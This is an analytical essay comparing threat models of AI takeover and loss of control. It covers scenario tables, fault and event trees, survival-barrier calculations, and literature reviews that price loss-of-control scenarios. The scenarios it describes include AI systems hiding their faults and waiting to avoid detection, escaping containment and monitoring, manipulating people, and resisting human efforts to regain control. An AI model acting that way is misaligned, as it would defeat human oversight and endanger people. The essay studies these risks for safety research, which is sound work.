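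| Scenario | Speed | Who takes over | Misalignment | When people can no longer recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, first version | Fast | One system | Outer | Once the AI has made itself superintelligent |
| Brain in a box, second version | Fast | One system | Inner | Once the AI has made itself superintelligent |
| Flash Economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Once people depend on well-defended factories |
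| Whimper | Slow | Many | Outer, fairly mild | At no particular moment |
| Sensor story | Slow | Many | Outer, worse | Once the machines can control what people see |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, worse still | Once people depend on well-defended factories |
| Bang | Slow | Many | Inner | During a crisis |
| Soft takeoff | Slow | One system | Either | Once one project can defeat all the others |

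Critch would probably object to the misalignment column because it covers only the systems' goals, and he thinks goals and competition are both valid explanations. He tells the Production Web in several versions. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. People die out in all of them because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. He compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. The explanation based on goals suggests giving each system better goals, and the one based on competition suggests reducing the pressure to compete.

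One objection is that a company whose AI has good goals could automate just as thoroughly, compete just as well, and pass the proceeds to its human owners. Critch replied that organisations that want only more resources tend to beat those that also value something else. His reply is weaker if a well-meaning company can reinvest everything now and pay people later, which is harder if keeping people fed and safe is expensive from the start.

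### Worse goals and earlier loss of control

The table is most useful for comparing the three scenarios that share a combination. Clarke and Martin compare a training objective to a window through which the AI sees the world. Training rewards the AI for making the view look good. The window is large and clear in the whimper because it includes many measures of human welfare and people's own judgements. It is smaller in the sensor story, and in the Production Web it shows little except output.

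They infer from this ordering that as the window gets worse, the point of no return comes sooner, and warning accidents (small or medium-sized failures that show people a system is unsafe) become more likely or more severe. They also infer that a story with a worse window needs stronger competitive pressure or faster progress to explain why nobody stops in time.

When a takeover can happen depends partly on how much skill it requires. An AI that must keep people's approval has to be very capable before it can take control without losing that approval. An AI that cares only about output can drain a region's water as soon as people cannot stop it. Control can therefore be lost to the second AI at a lower level of ability, but the date also depends on how fast ability grows, and a society that has seen several accidents might slow that growth. The whimper is also hard to compare on timing because,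 by Clarke and Martin's account, it never becomes irreversible at a definite point. There may still be a last year in which people could have recovered, but nobody living through that year could identify it as the last.

Better objectives may only delay a disaster. In a comment under Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Donald Hobson argues that most easily measured goals lead to a monstrous world if a system pursues them hard enough. An AI told to cut crime could improve schools, reduce lead pollution or eventually rewire people's brains, and Hobson sees no sharp line between these methods. Clarke and Martin are a little more hopeful about mild cases. They put the chance that some people survive the whimper at perhaps 50:50, think survival much less likely in the sensor story, and expect extinction in the Production Web. These figures are guesses, but they show how much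 depends on whether early good results last as the AI becomes more capable.

The argument about accidents is incomplete because an accident can serve as a warning only if people notice it. Training discourages only the harms that the window shows, so a poor window leaves more harms unpunished, but people must then discover those harms some other way. The fraudulent factory served as a warning only because somebody eventually found the missing revenue.

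Clarke and Martin also suggest that a factory AI and an auditing AI that both plan far ahead would foresee that people might catch them, and would wait until they were stronger, so there could be very few warnings, however bad their goals. Christiano adds that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one. Accidents could also do more harm than good, for instance if AI advisers misled a government so badly that people stopped trusting their institutions just when they needed to act together.

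Competitive pressure plays a different role in the argument because it is an assumption of the story, not a result of a bad goal. The story needs it to explain why companies continue as accidents mount, so a reader who doubts that any pressure is that strong should find the story less likely.

Clarke and Martin's two posts also contradict each other here. The first suggests that the sensor story needs somewhat more pressure than the whimper, while the second suggests that it assumes less, because people in it cooperate more to fix mistakes. The second view seems better, because people have a good reason to carry on when each fix appears to work, and the story doesn't need fierce competition to explain why they do. So pressure doesn't rise steadily with misalignment, although it probably has to be very strong in the Production Web.

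### What each story takes for granted

The second post is about these assumptions: which decisions people must get wrong, how strong the pressure on them is, how capable the AI must be when it acts, and whether quick fixes can keep it behaving as intended. The answers below are shorter versions of Clarke and Martin's.

| Scenario | Why nobody stops it | What the AI must be able to do | How well quick fixes work |
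|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | There is no time | Win from almost nothing | Nobody has time to try them |
| Flash Economy | It spreads fast and brings large benefits | Win from a strong position | Perhaps well, but there is little time |
| Whimper | It pays, and disasters are rare | Nothing special, since people hand over power | Fairly well for a while |
| Sensor story | It pays, and each accident gets a fix | Win from a strong position | Less well than in the whimper |
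| Production Web | Competition is very strong | Win from a strong position | For a while, with little effort behind them |
| Bang | Competition is strong despite growing damage | Win during a crisis | Badly |
| Soft takeoff | Rivals race for dominance | Defeat other advanced AIs | Not well enough in the leading project |

Fast scenarios need an extraordinarily capable AI, because it starts with no factories, money or allies. Slow scenarios can work with a less capable AI, but people must keep giving it resources for years while the evidence against doing so accumulates. Slowing a takeover down doesn't by itself make it more believable, since a slower scenario also needs an explanation for why everyone failed to use the extra time.

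It is hard to estimate even roughly how capable an AI must be to take over. Clarke and Martin describe two intuitions. An economist might say that a project would need a large share of the world's resources, because everyone else would unite against it. A historian might point out that Hitler controlled almost nothing in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later. His rise suggests that a small faction can win control of a large institution and use its strength, which is much easier if the institution has already handed many of its decisions to machines.

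Quick fixes are dangerous when they work on weak systems, give people confidence, and then fail on strong ones. There is no disaster if they always work, and if they never work, the continuing accidents may frighten governments into stopping. In 2021 Clarke and Martin thought AI was heading for the dangerous case, because the most workable way to train a system was to reward it for producing results that look good to people.

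Whether people would carry on despite repeated warnings depends partly on whether the danger is more like nuclear weapons or climate change. Governments have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, even when doing so might have brought a temporary advantage. They have been much slower to stop burning fossil fuels, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s. The nuclear comparison fits best when the harm would be immediate, obvious and likely to hit whoever caused it, while the climate comparison fits better when harm arrives late and falls mostly on others. The whimper resembles climate change, since people do get richer for a while and can reasonably disagree about whether anything is wrong. If the bang begins with a series of violent failures, it is harder to explain why people would carry on, because those failures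 would look more like the nuclear case.

Clarke and Martin also varied the assumptions to produce new scenarios. In one, which fills the gap they had noticed earlier, an AI with a single unusual skill, such as manipulation, exploits a weakness in society to take over. In another, early accidents badly weaken society before anyone can fix the systems, and a fairly ordinary AI takes control amid the disorder. In a third, AIs serve their own countries well but misjudge each other's strength and fight wars that nobody wanted. Clarke and Martin gave no evidence that any of these scenarios was likely, but listing existing plots would not have produced them.

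### Losing control when nothing seizes it

Experts in a survey assigned about half of the probability of an AI catastrophe to three of the seven scenarios, leaving the rest for other kinds of catastrophe. Two later proposals are a test of whether the table can also describe those other kinds.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanent decline, such as an attack by a superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks. These weaken the economy, political institutions and trust until a modest shock sets off a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Kasirzadeh argues that such harms can be early stages of existential risk, though many people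 treat them as separate social problems. Kasirzadeh doesn't explain how to recognise when a society has become too fragile, so for now it would be hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from setbacks a society could recover from.

Clarke and Martin's speed variable, shown in the table as fast or slow, describes how quickly AI improves, while Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative concerns how the harm builds up. In Christiano's bang scenario, AI improves slowly, society becomes more dependent on it over many years, and the end comes in a sudden cascade. Much of that fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative pattern. Christiano's story differs mainly in that it leaves behind capable, influence-seeking systems that people can't remove.

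An accumulative collapse also doesn't require misalignment. A propaganda tool that does what its owner wants can still damage trust in elections. If civilisation collapses, AI systems may not end up making the important decisions, so the event may not be a takeover. Critch's "Flash War", which isn't among the seven scenarios, may not be a takeover either, because no machine gains power. Two countries prepare to retaliate with everything they have, one country's warning system malfunctions, and everyone dies.

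In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a loss of control that is closer to a takeover. They argue that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society through ordinary incentives, without a sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. Chin works through one economic path, in which AI becomes capable enough for wide use, employers replace workers with it, and people who have lost their incomes can no longer pay for basic needs. Because there may be no single dangerous system to fix, prevention would depend largely on managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

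Gradual disempowerment is closest to the whimper in the table, and the two have the same speed and polarity. But the whimper's AI systems are outer misaligned, while in gradual disempowerment each company's AI could do exactly what the company asks even as people as a whole lose their influence. The misalignment column therefore needs a value for cases in which no individual system has a bad goal.

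The table also needs a variable for how people lose control. AI may seize it, people may hand it over, or people may lose it without anyone else gaining it. In the brain in a box scenario, AI seizes control. The whimper and gradual disempowerment are handovers, and an accumulative collapse may leave nobody in charge. Chin's variable for linearity doesn't distinguish these cases. It marks gradual loss of control as a process with feedback and cascades, but the bang also has those and ends with machines that won't give power back.

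Some stories would need more than one value. The Production Web starts as a handover and ends with factories that people can't retake, and in *AI 2027* handovers also come before the killing. A coder would also have to decide how much force a story implies. Clarke and Martin say that the whimper requires no takeover ability because people give power away. A reader who commented under *What failure looks like* objected to this kind of interpretation, arguing that Christiano's wording hides the robot armies. In the reader's view, if AI systems run everything of value, they also run the armies, and people who later changed their minds could not fight back.

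That comment bears on the main dispute about gradual scenarios, which is over what would stop people from reversing them. Some researchers argue that dependence and lost skills are not enough, because a society that still held power could retrain its workers and take back its decisions, even if doing so set it back. They think the loss becomes permanent only if AI systems resist, which would make the scenario a slow version of AI seeking power. Defenders of gradual scenarios can answer that the setback may be too great to accept, because a country that gave up automation while others kept it would fall behind economically and militarily, as some states do in the whimper scenario.

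Christiano's own explanation combines dependence with resistance. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he said that people would eventually have no alternative to the automated system, that the system could clearly stop them, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he largely means machines, would oppose going back. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes the most likely danger as a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. They might struggle to reverse course even without resistance, because they wouldn't know what to change.

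*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes another criticism, that Kasirzadeh's proposal and *Gradual Disempowerment* both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose control. This is a more serious problem for accumulative collapse, because the disruptions that weaken markets and governments would probably also hit the power grids, chip factories and investors that AI depends on. Progress might therefore stall before society broke down completely. Gradual disempowerment could withstand the objection more easily, because in that scenario the economy may keep growing after it stops needing people.

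## Trees that trace the steps to catastrophe

A table of variables does not show which events must happen before others. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, training goes wrong, a committee overrides the warnings, and then armies hand over their weapons. Stopping any of these steps might have saved people. Engineers who study accidents in power stations and aircraft draw such steps as trees whose branches are causes. The branches of Critch and Tsimerman's tree instead sort finished events into categories.

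A fault tree starts with a bad outcome, called the top event, and works back to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Gates join the events. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen before the event above can happen, while an OR gate requires only one. For example, an operating theatre goes dark if its only lamp breaks OR its power fails, and its power fails only if the mains AND the generator fail. Adding a second generator would not keep the theatre lit if the lamp broke.

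An event tree runs forwards from a starting event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system tries to copy itself to outside computers. Monitoring catches 80 per cent of such attempts, and operators stop 90 per cent of those it catches. The tree has three endings: caught and stopped (72 per cent), caught but not stopped (8 per cent) and never caught (20 per cent). The system gets out in 28 per cent of attempts, mostly because monitoring misses them.

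*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of both trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975. The study's engineers split a reactor disaster into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

### What the gates do to probabilities

Suppose that AI could take over by three independent routes, with chances of 5, 4 and 3 per cent. (These figures are invented too.) People avoid a takeover only if all three routes fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

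1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) ≈ 0.115

That is 11.5 per cent, slightly less than the sum of 12, because adding the figures would count some cases twice. Now suppose there is a single route with five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is:

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

That is 7.8 per cent, although every step is more likely than not.

Both results change if the events depend on one another, but by very different amounts. The most realistic form of dependence is a common cause. Suppose society is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a careless society and a 30 per cent chance in a careful one, so the average is still 60 per cent. For the three routes, suppose carelessness doubles each chance and care reduces it to zero, which also leaves the averages unchanged.

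| How the events are related | At least one of three routes | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Common cause, as above | 11.1% | 29.6% |
| Overlapping as much as possible | 5% | 60% |
| Overlapping as little as possible | 12% | 0% |

The common cause nearly quadruples the chance of the five-step story but hardly affects the three routes. Someone who treats the steps of a long story as independent when they share a cause will therefore greatly underestimate its probability.

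Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened avoids the problem, because multiplying such conditional probabilities is correct however the steps are related. But these estimates are hard to make well. Someone asked without any context whether generals would let an AI command their forces may say 5 per cent. If this is the fourth step of a story, the right question might be whether they would do so after two years of excellent advice from the AI, when a rival country is about to do the same.

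### From a seed AI to catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains the most detailed fault tree of an AI takeover. It covers one family of scenarios, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version builds a better one until one or more superintelligences exist, a process called takeoff. These superintelligences gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to cause a global catastrophe.

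Six conditions near the top of the tree are joined by AND gates, so the catastrophe happens only if all six are met. Barrett and Baum also use elements of influence diagrams, which show how decisions change the chances of events, to mark where people could intervene.

| Condition | Where the model lets people intervene |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Nowhere, since this is a fact about the world |
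| Someone builds a seed AI | Review boards stop or redirect risky projects |
| Containment fails | Designers confine the AI, other AIs police it, people enhance their own abilities, or review boards insist on containment |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | Funders and colleagues encourage safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Nowhere, though some researchers expect very intelligent minds to become cooperative |
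| Nothing deters the AI | Nowhere, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage cannot be deterred |

The lower branches contain many OR gates. For example, a seed AI could be a new design, a software copy of a human brain, or something else. The brain copy has an AND gate, because somebody must scan a brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run it. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from the review boards to each kind of project, since a board might easily find a large laboratory that imitates parts of the brain but miss an AI that emerges from networks already in use.

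The model has 30 arrows for safety research. It includes three approaches to safe goals: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways, such as through a mistaken theory or sabotage, and each failure can occur before or during takeoff. This detail helps a funder see that "more safety research" could mean 30 different things with very different effects.

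Barrett and Baum gave none of the events a probability because they considered the values too uncertain. In places they were also unsure whether to draw an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, four safety measures could go into a seed AI before launch, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as the AI improves itself. Any one of them might be enough, so that the AI is unsafe only if all four fail (an AND gate). But all four might be necessary, since safe goals are useless if they later change, and then a single failure would make the AI unsafe (an OR gate). Barrett and Baum label this gate "AND/OR?".

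If each measure independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the AI is unsafe 6 per cent of the time with an AND gate and 94 per cent of the time with an OR gate. Estimating the 50 per cent figures more carefully would not correct the error from choosing the wrong gate.

The containment branch has a similar problem, which Barrett and Baum do not point out. They write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence, they write that an AI gains its advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. The second version fits their definition of containment better, because either safeguard could be enough to stop the AI. If each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75 per cent under the first version and 25 per cent under the second.

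The top event in Barrett and Baum's tree is a catastrophe, and for their model they assume that losing control of humanity's future is not in itself catastrophic. An AI that governed everyone and harmed nobody would therefore not bring about the top event, even if people rejected its goals. In a tree about AI takeover, rather than the harm that follows, the top event would be lower down, where the AI gains its advantage and has goals that people would not endorse. Barrett and Baum's tree also does not cover Christiano's whimper or gradual disempowerment, because neither needs a seed AI.

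### Many ways to go wrong

In Barrett and Baum's tree, the alternatives appear mostly in the lower branches. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala 2018) is mainly about such alternatives. Discussion of AI risk had concentrated on one story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. Sotala agrees with critics that such a specific story carries many burdensome details, but replies that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that A or B or C could happen and any one of them could be disastrous.

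The alternatives fall under five questions: how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it is when it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it becomes free to act, and how many AIs there are. Superintelligence is only one possible source of capability. An AI could also be dangerous because of a single "crucial capability", such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare. According to Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. The level of skill that is dangerous also depends on the defences the AI faces, so no fixed threshold would work.

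The AI doesn't have to escape. Its owners might release it for profit, for ideological reasons, because they trust it, or because they are dying and have little to lose. It could also be in charge while formally confined. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, few managers would risk their jobs by ignoring it. The officials in *AI 2027* who consult Agent-5 for hours every day are in much the same position.

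Sotala also describes a lower threshold than a decisive strategic advantage. A *major* strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, defined as serious damage to well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI with rivals might settle for this. If two AIs could each win control of the world with enough preparation, the longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding now and a 5 per cent chance next year therefore has a reason to act now. In one of Sotala's examples, "the wars of the desperate AIs", several fairly weak systems reason this way and do enormous damage before people contain them.

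That story is a catastrophe but not a takeover, because people are still in charge at the end. Another example, "the gradual takeover", is also labeled "major", although its AIs end up making all the decisions. The size of the advantage therefore measures how much harm an AI could do, and a coder would have to record separately who governs afterwards.

If the capability level at which an AI stops cooperating is counted as either low or high, Sotala's options allow 648 combinations, of which the summary describes four. Having hundreds of combinations doesn't make a catastrophe likely, because some may be impossible and a new route under an OR gate adds only the chance that it succeeds when every other route fails. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) points out that the routes to a decisive advantage overlap, because an AI that has gained power gradually might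 later find a way to become much more powerful. Adding the chances of the gradual and sudden routes would count that scenario twice.

### Failures with and without a winner

In 2021 and 2022, a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks tried to map how the main disputed claims about AI affect one another, including claims about the speed of progress and the success of particular research programmes. The map leads to four failure modes, each a point of no return after which an existential catastrophe is very likely. The researchers did not model the catastrophes themselves because there seemed to be too many ways they could unfold.

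| Failure mode | Does anyone gain a decisive advantage? | Is the AI misaligned? | Does society depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophically misaligned AI | Yes, one project or a coalition | Yes, or the people directing it have terrible aims | Not necessarily |
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | No | Yes, it pursues poor stand-ins for what people want | Probably |
| Correlated automation failure | No | Yes, and it seeks influence | Probably |
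| Extreme Moloch | No | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The middle two are broader versions of Christiano's whimper and bang. In "extreme Moloch", named after an essay about destructive competition, AI does what its owners want, but the owners compete so fiercely that they destroy most of what they value. Like gradual disempowerment, this failure can happen without an AI that has a bad goal. It may not be a takeover, since people could still be giving the orders.

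The map divides the outcomes by whether anyone gains a decisive advantage, and catastrophically misaligned AI cannot occur together with any of the other three. Its probability could be added to the chance that at least one of the others occurs, without the double counting in Sotala's routes.

Each failure has its own tree of causes. Misaligned AI, for instance, requires that someone builds very capable AI, that nobody has aligned it in advance, and that people cannot correct its faults as they appear. Correction is harder if the AI hides its faults or if progress is fast. A decisive advantage also requires that governments, laws and rival AIs fail to prevent it.

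The researchers were unsure how large a lead that would take. For a cautious estimate, they assumed a project has won once it produces more than half of the world's output, even if it never attacks or manipulates anyone. A project that began with 1 per cent of world output and doubled every year, while the rest of the economy did not grow, would take more than six years to reach that point. Manipulation or conquest could be much quicker.

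The project's researchers listed several faults in this part of the map. It separates outcomes too sharply, and it leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some AIs are aligned. The last omission is serious because aligned AIs might be the best defence against misaligned ones.

### Survival stories

If a catastrophe needs all six of Barrett and Baum's conditions, preventing any one of them would avert it. An argument from many alternatives can therefore be reassuring as well as alarming, depending on whether it lists ways to fail or ways to be saved. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways to be saved:

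- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity survives if at least one barrier holds, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first barrier fails, multiplied by the chance that each later barrier fails given that the earlier ones failed. They calculate this chance for several imaginary people, who give each barrier the following chances of success.

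| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

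Two of the paper's other figures are wrong, though neither error affects its main argument. A "hesitant pessimist" gives each barrier a 5 to 25 per cent chance of working, and the paper puts the resulting chance of destruction between 24 and 81 per cent. The lower figure should be 32 per cent (0.75⁴). The paper also says the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. It is only about three times as high, and 6,561 is the ratio between their chances of destruction.

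Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5 per cent, because each barrier faces a serious problem. AI that can improve AI makes a technical plateau doubtful, and even millions of AIs of merely human ability might be dangerous. A ban would require rival countries to agree and keep agreeing. Accidents might persuade them, but cars kill more than a million people a year and are still legal. Alignment only requires AIs to be indifferent to people, but AIs and people will compete for scarce resources. If indifferent AIs left for space, companies would build useful ones that stayed.

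The paper looks ahead a few thousand years, so oversight has to work for that long. A 95 per cent chance of lasting even one thousand years would require keeping the risk of failure to about one in 20,000 a year. Over only thirty years, the same chance would allow an annual risk more than thirty times as high.

The philosophers argue that anyone who wants to keep the danger below 5 per cent must be very confident in at least some of the barriers. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 per cent chance of holding, alignment and oversight together need at least a 75 per cent chance. But moderate confidence in all four barriers is also enough, since giving each a 53 per cent chance puts the danger at 0.47⁴, or 4.9 per cent. The moderate optimist needs to be only slightly more hopeful to get below 5 per cent, so whether a reader's estimate falls below that threshold depends heavily on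 how damaging they find the four problems.

The estimate also depends on how many barriers the philosophers list. If someone unsure about everything gives each barrier a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 6.25 per cent with four barriers but 3.1 per cent with five. The paper allows for "other survival stories", and Barrett and Baum's tree suggests two, that other AIs might stop a dangerous one or that something might deter it.

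The calculation doesn't assume that the barriers are independent, but a careless reader could easily use it as if they were. Suppose a reader thinks oversight generally has a 50 per cent chance of working. If alignment has failed because an AI is good at hiding its goals, oversight will also be harder, and its chance of working might drop to 20 per cent. The moderate optimist's estimate of the risk would then rise from 6.25 to 10 per cent.

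The barriers also affect one another, which is lost when each is counted only as a success or a failure. A ban that collapsed after twenty years would count as a failed cultural plateau, but it might give researchers the time they needed to solve alignment. The paper's method includes this effect only if the reader accounts for it when estimating the chance of alignment.

The chance of an AI takeover could be considerably higher than the figures for destruction in the last column, because Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful choice as destruction, but not the loss of political control alone. If AIs ran every government against people's wishes but left them free in their private lives, humanity would have survived by this definition.

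### Pathways in newer work

Chin's pathways are simpler than fault trees. Each runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences. In the pathway for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI (the hazard) makes biological weapons and builds drones (the event), and humans go extinct (the consequence). Chin took this example from a work of fiction because arguments for a sudden takeover rarely spell out the physical steps. The pathway for gradual loss of control is the economic one described earlier, with generally capable AI as the hazard.

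The diagrams show where a safeguard could act. In the sudden case, nearly all the safeguards have to act before the event, such as halting development as AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research. In the gradual case, few people would want to remove the hazard, because customers are paying for AI that is good at many tasks. But the format fits some risks badly. Environmental damage from data centres builds up without any single event, and Chin writes that the event in a geopolitical crisis could be almost anything.

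Each diagram follows one example, so it works like a single branch of a fault tree and can't show how many other branches there are. Chin also classifies gradual loss of control inconsistently. The discussion gives its values on the competency and order dimensions as "variable", but the summary table lists them as "competent" and "first-order". Two independent coders would probably be even less consistent than one author.

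The October 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* deals with a different weakness of many trees, which is that everything passes through a disaster. It considers three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a loss of human influence that people can't reverse. It then divides the total risk according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe also occurs:

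P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe. The analysis gives no numbers, but an invented example shows why the last term matters. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and Q is 80 per cent, the catastrophe branch contributes 2 percentage points of risk. If gradual disempowerment without any disaster has a 3 per cent chance, the total risk is 5 per cent, and most of it comes from gradual disempowerment, against which food stores and emergency plans would do little good.

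Q can also be misleading by itself. In the same example, 8 of the 10 percentage points of risk come from disasters that people recover from. Suppose a new safeguard removes 5 of those 8 points and half a point of the unrecoverable 2. The permanent risk drops from 2 to 1.5 per cent, yet Q falls from 80 to 67 per cent because the safeguard prevents mostly recoverable disasters.

The formula only records which events happen together, so a catastrophe in the first term need not have caused the permanent outcome. The race ending of *AI 2027* belongs in that term because it includes mass killing, although people in the story had probably lost control well before the killing began.

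The analysis lists six barriers that might have to fail for an autonomous AI with the wrong goals to cause a catastrophe: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery. The list resembles the survival stories, but its order is only illustrative. Several barriers may work at the same time, and some dangers bypass one entirely. For example, if a person misuses an AI that follows instructions perfectly, alignment in the narrow sense has not failed. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply six chances of failure for every kind of danger.

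### Why probabilities are hard to assign

If these trees had reliable numbers, a government could compare the value of a review board and a new monitoring system. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed why such numbers are still hard to find. The workshop mostly concerned deliberate misuse of AI and covered only some kinds of loss of control, but reliable numbers are at least as hard to find for takeovers.

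Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a pump might fail, but general-purpose AI can be used almost anywhere, so nobody can list all its failures in advance. Any tree is therefore likely to be missing branches, and the workshop concluded that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help someone choose between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

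Dependence between inputs is also a practical problem. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI that improves at one step of an attack has usually improved at others too. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Bayesian networks, in which the chance of each event depends on the state of its causes, can represent these links but require far more probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024. The standard version also can't contain loops, so it has difficulty representing scenarios in which reliance on AI weakens oversight and weaker oversight increases that reliance.

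More detail doesn't necessarily make a tree more accurate. In the five-step story, raising each step's probability from 60 to 70 per cent raises the result from 7.8 to 16.8 per cent, and lowering it to 50 per cent reduces the result to 3.1 per cent. Few people could confidently choose between 50, 60 and 70 per cent for a step that has never happened. Experts can estimate the missing probabilities, but the workshop participants warned that experts also need evidence to give useful answers.

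Modellers can estimate the average yearly damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success does. Ten attacks a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of doing $50 million of damage, would cost an average of $10 million a year. But a worldwide, irreversible takeover could happen only once, so it has no yearly rate to measure. Nobody can check a takeover model against past takeovers, as insurers check flood models against past floods, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it.

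Parts of a tree are easier to check than the whole. Researchers can run trials of how much an AI helps beginners with one step, or study how safeguards failed in real accidents, and compare the results with the model. The workshop also favoured building several models with different assumptions instead of trying to perfect one. Even if the models produce different totals, the same safeguard may help most in all of them.

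In the event tree for the escaping AI, halving the share of attempts that monitoring misses would cut escapes from 28 to 19 per cent, while halving the share of detected attempts that operators fail to stop would cut them only to 24 per cent. An analyst who believed both kinds of failure were twice as common would put escapes at 52 per cent, and the same two improvements would cut them to 36 and 46 per cent respectively. The money should go to monitoring under either set of estimates, even though they differ greatly on the danger.

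## Reviews that code the published literature

Reviewers code texts much as film scholars code films, and build their categories from what they find. They can therefore catch routes to disaster that many people take seriously but that someone drawing a fault tree might overlook. Other people can also repeat the search and dispute the coding. However, reviewers can't include a route that nobody has written about, as a fault tree can, and they count popular ideas many times. Ten papers that retell Bostrom's paperclip example, for instance, would be evidence of his influence but would describe only one danger.

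The result also depends on how the reviewers find their texts. Searching for the phrase "loss of control" would miss much of the writing about it, because authors used other words, and searching only academic journals would miss *AI 2027* and Christiano's stories, which appeared online. Recent reviewers have searched in very different ways, and some of their findings reflect the search method as much as the literature.

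### Putting a price on loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tried to resolve conflicts between official definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. Read literally, that covers a coding agent that deletes a database against instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude that case.

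Stix and colleagues read 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments to see how researchers describe loss of control. They kept passages that explained in detail how an outcome came about and fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate an economic cost.

They wanted to place each scenario on two measures: severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used the estimated cost for both, and proposed three degrees:

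- *Deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. The threshold comes from a 2011 American risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The new figure allows for inflation.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

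| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI steals money and harasses people who try to stop it | The story mentions "billions" | $3 billion | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if anxiety disorders rose by 1 percentage point among American adults | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AIs that run power grids cause blackouts | 5–15% of American and EU demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
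| American and Chinese military AIs start skirmishes | Trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
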